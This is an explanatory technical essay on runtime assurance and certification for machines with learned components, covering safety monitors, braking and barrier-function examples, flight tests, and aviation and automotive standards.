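Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why the monitor has to look ahead. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe form the recoverable set, R. Engineers have to prove two things about it:

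1. No state in R is itself a violation, and if the backup takes over in R, the machine stays in R.
2. The switch passes on the complex controller's command only if the machine will still be in R at the next check.

If the machine starts in R, it always stays there. The argument is the same induction as for a loop, with R as the loop invariant and the time between two checks as one pass. Neither proof depends on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain a network without redoing the proofs. Hobbs and colleagues add that the complex controller still needs to be reasonably good. If it kept triggering the backup, the machine would stay safe but would be useless.

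### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate b, it needs

v × t + v² / (2b) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

R contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves at least this much room, so the monitor must order braking at 50 metres or earlier. How much earlier depends on how often it checks. If it checks every tenth of a second and the planner can accelerate the vehicle by 3 metres per second every second, the vehicle could be 2 metres closer and slightly faster at the next check, so the monitor has to act at about 53.4 metres.

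*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) proves a similar example without the reaction time. It treats the controller as an untrusted black box and checks each acceleration the controller requests against a model of the motion. If the request would leave too little room to brake, a fallback replaces it. The prediction has to end when the vehicle stops, because the braking formula would otherwise have the vehicle roll backwards.

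Now suppose that the perception system overstates the distance by 10 metres. When it reports 50 metres, the true distance is 40. The vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 30 metres for braking, so it reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = √100 = 10 metres per second.

The monitor, the switch and the brakes have all met their specifications. The proof is only as good as the measured distance.

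If engineers knew the error never exceeded 10 metres, they could set the monitor to act at a reported 60 metres. But, as with detecting pedestrians, nobody can prove such a limit for every camera image. No margin helps if the perception system misses the obstacle.

The monitor therefore shouldn't rely on the network it supervises to measure distance. Copies of a program share its faults, and *GURU* notes that the established defence in nuclear control systems is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same reasoning to perception, where different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

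Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes several different monitors, built from conventional algorithms, for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The slides also question whether the monitors and the backup can be easier to verify than the learned component. For obstacles they sometimes can, since a laser scanner only has to detect something solid, while the planner may also have to tell a child from a plastic bag. But a monitor that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway needs to know the aircraft's position. If a simple program could reliably work that out from the camera images, there would be little need for the learned component.

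### Finding the recoverable set

R has a short formula for a vehicle and a wall, but usually not for an aircraft. Reachability analysis can calculate R by finding the states from which some permitted command keeps the machine safe. The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of quantities in the state grows. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and eight need 10¹⁶.

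Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation. Engineers start with a small set of clearly safe states, such as standing still in front of the wall. At each check, the monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would produce, then simulates the backup from there. If the simulated machine reaches the small set without breaking a limit, the switch can pass on the command. Each check takes one short simulation, but errors in the model add up as the simulation gets longer.

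A barrier function turns the edge of R into a rule about commands. It is a function h of the state that is at least 0 inside R and negative outside. For the vehicle, if the brakes respond at once, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/10. One possible rule is that h must never shrink by more than its own value per second:

dh/dt ≥ −h.

If h is 20 metres, it can shrink by at most 20 metres per second. At 0 it cannot shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. For the vehicle, the rule limits the acceleration a to at most 5 × (h/v − 1). At 20 metres per second this gives:

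| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The software passes on the allowed command closest to the planner's. The vehicle therefore slows gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would do nothing until about 40 metres and then brake fully. The function h is called a control barrier function if the machine can always satisfy the rule within its physical limits, as it can here by braking fully.

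### A fighter aircraft with a hostile pilot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a system based on control barrier functions. In September 2024 they installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup, which turns the aircraft through 180 degrees at constant altitude:

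command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here β is a setting, and h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the recoverable set. Guardrails finds h by simulating the backup turn. λ is close to 0 well inside the set, where the pilot has control, and is 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control.

The pilot tried to break the limits, and the team completed all 14 planned tests in five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In a ten-minute test that combined an altitude floor, a load limit and a virtual fence around an area of airspace, the aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the fence.

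The load on the pilot was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails clamped the command to keep it there, as the drone's limiter does. The commanded load stayed in range, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the team modeled. Proving the clamping code correct would not have prevented the overshoot.

The guarantee applies to that model, which treats the aircraft as a point that always travels in the direction of its nose, with no wind. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed as the pilot pushed against the limit. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the pilot less control there, but they chose not to.

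The flights are good evidence that this kind of software can keep a real aircraft within limits against a hostile operator. They are weaker evidence about learned components, because no neural network flew the aircraft. The limits were also on altitude, load and position, which aircraft measure well. None of the tests required finding an obstacle in a camera image.

### Monitors that check the model

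If the model of the machine is wrong, a monitor based on it can fail without warning. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method generates monitors that also check the model.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the logic behind it. This logic extends Hoare triples to programs whose steps can include differential equations, so a single program can describe both the software and the motion. A typical theorem has the form

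P → [α]Q,

which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of α. For the vehicle, α repeats two steps: the controller picks an acceleration, then the vehicle moves for up to a tenth of a second. P states that there is room to brake, and Q that the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. People prove such theorems in a tool called KeYmaera X, which they have used for ground robots, railways and an airborne collision-avoidance system.

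The theorem applies to a real vehicle only while the vehicle moves as α describes. A ModelPlex monitor therefore takes two successive measurements and checks whether some run of α could lead from one to the other. Searching for such a run while the vehicle is driving would take too long, so ModelPlex reduces the check in advance, by proved steps, to an arithmetic formula that the vehicle's computer can evaluate. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors show only part of the state.

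Suppose the vehicle starts braking at 20 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it should be travelling at 19.5 metres per second and be 1.975 metres closer to the obstacle. If it is still travelling at 19.7, perhaps because the road is wet, no run of α fits and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm may come too late, because if the vehicle slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs almost 67 metres to stop, and it started braking 50 metres from the obstacle.

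This check would also miss the perception error in the braking example, because a distance estimate that is always 10 metres too large still shrinks at the right rate.

### Which parts are ordinary code?

The vehicle's switching decision takes a few lines of Dafny, with distances in centimetres and speeds in centimetres per second:

```
method Choose(d: int, v: int, wanted: int) returns (a: int)
  ensures 1000 * d <= 500 * v + v * v ==> a == -500
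  ensures 1000 * d >  500 * v + v * v ==> a == wanted
{
  if 1000 * d <= 500 * v + v * v { a := -500; }
  else { a := wanted; }
}
```

The condition is the stopping-distance formula multiplied by 1,000, with no margin for the time between checks. Dafny can prove this automatically, and existing tools could repair the proof after an edit. But the proof doesn't show that d is the true distance or that the brakes can achieve the assumed deceleration of 500.

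| Part | What a proof needs |
|---|---|
| Switch, limits on commands, checks for old readings | the code and its contract |
| Monitor's formula | the code, and a proof that the formula follows from the model |
| Backup controller | the code and a model of the machine |
| Recoverable set | equations of motion, braking rate, worst expected wind |
| Measured distance | evidence about the sensors |

Automated proof generation suits the parts at the top of the table best. It could also help prove theorems about the model, since finding an invariant for α is much like finding one for a loop, and KeYmaera X would reject a wrong one. The braking rate has to be measured. If a proof treats it as a symbol b, fitting new brakes changes only the value of b, and the proof stays valid.

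Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) divide the work similarly in *SOTER*. A programmer supplies the complex controller, the backup and functions that measure how safe a state is, and a compiler generates the switching code. They used SOTER on a surveillance drone that, under its off-the-shelf flight controller alone, overshot turns at high speed and hit obstacles. They report that SOTER kept both simulated and real drones safe, even after they planted faults in the complex controller. However, they assumed no wind, fixed obstacles known in advance, and an accurate estimate of the drone's position.

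All of this code must also run where the planner cannot corrupt it, for example in a separate program on seL4.

### The costs of a backup

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The US Air Force's F-16s carry a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

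During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which a recovery could still clear the ground.

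A safety backup reduces a learned planner's performance. Each metre of margin for sensor errors makes the vehicle brake for more obstacles that it would otherwise have steered around. Control can also switch back and forth, with the backup slowing the vehicle and the planner speeding it up again. To limit this, SOTER returns control to the planner only in a smaller, safer region, and other designs keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a variant, Neural Simplex, that passes some information from the backup to the complex controller so that the backup needs to take over less often.

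Some machines have no safe way to stop. A car can brake to a halt, though this is dangerous in a motorway lane, but an aeroplane would fall if it stopped in the air. Its backup can instead fly in a circle known to be clear, and a spacecraft's can enter an orbit that avoids collisions. These manoeuvres keep the machine safe for a while, but an aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel. SOTER has a separate monitor that makes the drone land while the battery still has enough charge.

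Late information can be as harmful as wrong information. At 20 metres per second, a distance reading that is half a second old is 10 metres too large, so the vehicle again hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Engineers therefore have components send regular "heartbeat" signals and reject readings that are old or implausible. The kernel underneath the monitor can also delay it, and seL4 currently has no proved limit on how long its calls take.

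A system that detects a fault still needs a safe way to respond. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a wrong estimate of which way is up it could pull the aircraft into the ground. A competent pilot can fly on without it, but an unproved planner can't be trusted to, so the planner's backup must work without the failed sensor.

A monitor also protects only against the dangers it measures. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) looks for these dangers before anyone builds the monitor, using a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. It works out which constraints the monitor would have to enforce. Such an analysis can find hazards that programmers would overlook, but it can't show that it has found every hazard.

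Multiple monitors can conflict. For instance, pulling away from the ground might take an aircraft into a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first and another that considers several dangers together. The second is better but costs much more to develop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that most such systems check for immediate dangers but not whether the vehicle can still finish its task. Its framework checks whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

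### A plan for larger models

Zheng and colleagues propose a Foundation Model Assurance Stack for machines that use large general models such as vision-language models. The stack is a research agenda and has not been demonstrated as a system. It combines designing systems so that a model's output has a defined meaning, testing those systems, and proving properties of the parts that have exact specifications. A Simplex layer then uses the results while the machine is running.

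The general model can propose anything, but the Simplex layer controls whether a proposal takes effect. It can reject or change a single command, or hand control to the backup if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. Proofs supply the conditions to monitor, and tests help set thresholds, such as how uncertain the model can be before the backup takes over. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold from tests is not a formal guarantee. They add that some proved properties can't be monitored, because they depend on future events or on physical quantities that no sensor measures.

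They recommend starting with tasks whose results a program can check independently, such as writing invariants or verifying small safety components. The next step is to combine evidence about parts, and then to move on to complete machines. They leave direct verification of general models until last and argue that safe use shouldn't have to wait for it. Some pieces already exist, such as RusTReach, which combines a learned navigation policy with reachability analysis during operation. But Zheng and colleagues still list objects missing from the machine's description of the scene, such as an undetected pedestrian, as an open problem.

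## What evidence do certification rules accept?

An engineer with a proof about the drone's limiter still has to convince an aviation authority. Authorities approve aircraft based on documented evidence, and industry standards describe what that evidence should be. Committees wrote these standards for code that people design line by line. The standards already allow formal proof, but they fit trained networks badly.

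### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, is the usual standard for software on aircraft. Developers first assign the software a level based on the worst effect of a failure. The level determines how many objectives they have to meet, such as "the source code complies with the low-level requirements".

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
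|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition within every decision |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision, both ways |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no requirement |
| E | none | 0 | no requirement |

Much of the work is tracing requirements to the code and tests based on them. For the drone, a system requirement might be that the flight controller never receives a speed above 20 metres per second. Engineers use this to derive a requirement on the limiter, then write the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They record every link, so a reviewer can start from a line of code and find the requirements behind it.

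The team writes tests from the requirements, then measures which code the tests run. Suppose a programmer left a demonstration mode in the limiter that halves every speed. No requirement mentions this mode, so no test switches it on, and the coverage report shows that its lines never ran. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if the command is negative or the sensor has failed", this takes three tests, one with neither condition true and one with each condition true alone.

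### Proof in place of tests

The DO-333 supplement lets a team meet many of these objectives by formal analysis. The limiter's proof covers every command, so it can replace tests that check only a few. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the team must justify every assumption.

A proof doesn't run any code, so the team needs a substitute for test coverage. DO-333 asks them to show that the requirements specify the right output for every input condition and that the code contains nothing extra. For example, a limiter with the demonstration mode, which halves the speed, still meets the contract 0 ≤ r ≤ max, because half of an allowed speed is also in that range. If the contract also requires commands already in range to pass through unchanged, the proof fails and reveals the mode.

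A proof about source code also needs evidence that the compiler preserves the proved property. Some tests on the real processor are still required because the finished program has to work with the hardware.

Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests before DO-333 existed. Its engineers reported in 2009 that they had done this for some of the most critical software on the A380, under the previous edition of the standard. The authorities accepted the proofs as evidence that individual C functions met their low-level requirements. Airbus still needed the rest of the evidence for the software, including tests of the integrated system.

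### Qualifying the checker instead of the AI

If a team relies on a tool's output without verifying it in some other way, it has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use. The rules are in DO-330, which has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. For level A software they would apply to the drone's tools roughly as follows:

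| Tool | What a fault could do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator whose output nobody verifies | put an error into the aircraft | TQL-1 |
| Proof checker that replaces tests and other verification as well | miss an error | TQL-4 |
| Proof checker that replaces only the check it automates | miss an error | TQL-5 |
| Language model that writes proofs for the checker | produce a bad proof, which the checker rejects | none |

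The last row follows from the rule, because the checker verifies everything the model contributes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same principle to AI tools in general. It writes in a September 2026 conference paper that a tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). The paper doesn't discuss proof checkers, so a team would still need its certification authority to accept this reading.

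The argument holds only if the team locks the theorem and the axioms, so that the model can change only the proof. If a model also writes the limiter's code, that code goes through the same verification as a person's. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, holds companies responsible for their products and evidence, however they created them.

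People still have to review whether the formal contract matches the written requirement, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the requirements would make the drone safe. At level A, someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives. A team also has to follow bug reports about its checker, since even Lean's kernel has accepted invalid proofs.

### Why tracing and coverage fail for networks

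The FAA roadmap explains why tracing requirements fails for learned components. Engineers normally derive each lower-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the link. The lowest-level description of a learned component is the trained network itself, and nobody can connect each of its thousands of weights to a requirement.

Even the two-unit toy planner, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has this problem. Retraining changed its second unit's weight from 1 to 0.4, which made the planner break the speed limit of 1.5, but no written requirement explains either value.

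Coverage misses the fault too. The code that runs the network is a short loop:

```
for each unit:
    z = weighted sum of its inputs
    if z > 0: output z
    else:     output 0
```

In a single test with x = 0.5, the first unit's sum is 0.5 and the second's is −0.5, so the test runs every statement and takes both branches of the decision. This achieves the coverage required at level A, but the planner outputs 0.5, well below the limit, with both the good weights and the faulty ones.

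The substitute now being developed is to trace requirements to data. If the planner has to recognise people from 4 metres away in daylight, engineers work out which distances, clothes, lighting and backgrounds the images must include, and how accurate the labels must be. EASA expects, among other things, evidence that the data are representative, that the network also performs well on data it wasn't trained on, and that someone monitors it in service. Reviewers can inspect this evidence, but deciding whether a set of images is representative still requires judgement.

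### Where the aviation rules stood in late 2026

EASA has made the most detailed proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, which leaves aircraft and motor vehicles largely to the rules of their own sectors (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*). Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal is to set requirements for particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

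EASA also publishes a concept paper with technical guidance. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that may have no person present, such as deliveries by a drone that flies itself.

The industry's own standard for machine learning is late. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019. It first reviewed existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and is now writing a new one, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. In late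 October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting material due in June 2027.

The first edition will also be narrow. The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes any network whose failure could bring down an airliner. It might cover the drone's planner, because the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for small uncrewed aircraft even where a system could cause a loss of control.

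The FAA works project by project, agreeing on criteria with the company in an "issue paper" for each product. It plans to turn repeated decisions into general policy. In its roadmap, the FAA scheduled the first position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, though this doesn't rule out policy issued earlier.

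The FAA is also exploring a more general test with NASA, called the Overarching Properties. A developer has to argue that the specification captures what people want (intent), that the system meets it (correctness), and that anything in the system beyond the specification causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Proof mostly supports correctness. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, which makes sense for a neural network with thousands of weights that can't be traced to any requirement.

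The roadmap names one approved use of machine learning. The latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance, ACAS X, replaced hand-designed rules with risk models that the FAA describes as developed through machine learning. Their developers calculated tables of scores in advance, and the equipment on the aircraft looks them up. The standard therefore covers fixed tables, and the neural networks that Reluplex analysed were an experimental replacement for such tables. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that AI supports commercial aviation operations but still faces certification hurdles in safety-critical roles.

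### Certifying the monitor

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance first published in 2017, describes how to use a complex function without fully assuring it. The monitor, the switch and the backup need the assurance level required for the hazard, while the complex function can have a lower one. Most of the evidence then concerns ordinary code, to which DO-178C and DO-333 apply well.

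The standard doesn't settle whether a particular monitor is good enough. The FAA lists questions that a developer has to answer: whether the model used for monitoring is right, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't used as the main system if it is guaranteed to be safe. The last question is easy to answer for the drone, because its backup can stop and land but can't deliver a parcel.

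A monitor sometimes needs the same ability as the network it checks, such as perception in poor visibility. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes this as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, assesses runtime assurance among other techniques and still recommends new standards for AI.

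### Road vehicles

Car standards separate two kinds of failure that aviation has tended to treat together. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken sensor, and includes formal verification among its recommended methods for the more critical software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera network runs exactly as trained but misses a pedestrian in low sun.

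If the drone were a car, ISO 26262 would cover a mistake in the limiter's code, and ISO 21448 would cover a planner that fails to recognise a brick wall. Proofs about code help much more with the first kind of failure than with the second. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components and covers topics such as training data and the assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

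### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case combines all this evidence. In a common format, a claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence is something like a test result or a proof, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses this format.

Suppose the top claim is that the drone is acceptably safe to deliver parcels in one suburb, in daylight and in winds up to 10 metres per second. Engineers have lowered its maximum speed to 4 metres per second and added a laser sensor, with a monitor that orders braking. The brakes still slow the drone by 2.5 metres per second every second. If they respond within 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is

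4 × 0.1 + 4² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.4 + 3.2 = 3.6 metres.

The case could have these parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards and the safety limits are adequate | hazard analysis, outside review | judgement |
| The motors stay within rated power whatever the planner does | checked proofs of the contracts and how they combine | proof |
| Only the limiter can write to the controller's input | seL4's integrity theorem; review of permissions and of the camera's memory access | proof and judgement |
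| The drone stops within 3.6 metres | proof of the formula; braking trials in wind | proof and test statistics |
| The laser detects every relevant obstacle from 4 metres | trial encounters | test statistics |
| Braking starts within 0.1 seconds | timing measurements on the drone | test statistics |
| The formal contracts match the written requirements | independent review, examples the contracts must reject | judgement |
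| Flights stay within the stated conditions | weather limits, procedures, reports from service | judgement |

The argument about obstacles depends on several rows together. The laser must detect the wall from 4 metres away, the command to stop must arrive in time, and the brakes must stop the drone within 3.6 metres.

Suppose the laser missed nothing in 3,000 trial encounters. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate is below about 0.1%. If every flight depended on the laser once, this evidence could not rule out one collision in 1,000 flights, however many proofs the other rows contained. If the planner avoids 99% of obstacles without help and its failures are unrelated to the laser's, the figure falls to one in 100,000. But glass in low sun might cause both sensors to miss an obstacle, so the assumption that the failures are unrelated also needs evidence, and part of that evidence will be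 judgement.

### What an update reopens

Lee and colleagues note that traditional cases largely stay settled until the next design change. The drone's software changes often, and each change affects different rows:

| Change | What tools can regenerate | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tidies the limiter's code | proofs, tests on the processor, coverage, timing measurements | confirm which rows the change affects |
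| The limiter's contract changes | the same, and the check that contracts fit together | approve the new contract and review its effect on safety |
| The team retrains the planner | simulated flights, network verification | judge whether the tests are still representative |
| The proof checker gets a new version | every proof | decide whether its qualification still holds |
| The drone gets a heavier battery | calculations with the new braking rate | measure that rate in new trials |
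| The drone starts flying in snow | simulations, if they include snow | revise the top claim and review every row |

Automation helps most in the top row, where a development pipeline can rerun nearly everything after a commit. The pipeline can also check that every requirement is still linked to code and a test, but it can't check whether those links make sense.

Retraining the planner doesn't affect the proof about the motors, but the claim that the planner avoids 99% of obstacles has to be checked again. The FAA wants each new version of a learned component to go through safety assurance, and notes that this limits how often a company can update the component. If the planner runs on another company's hosted model, the provider may change the model without telling the drone's maker, a problem Lee and colleagues raise for AI systems in general.

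Rerunning the same tests isn't always enough either. If engineers keep retraining the planner until it passes a fixed set of trial encounters, they have in effect chosen it for its score on that set, and the 99% may overstate how well it does elsewhere. A fair estimate needs encounters the engineers haven't used before, which may require new test flights for a physical drone.
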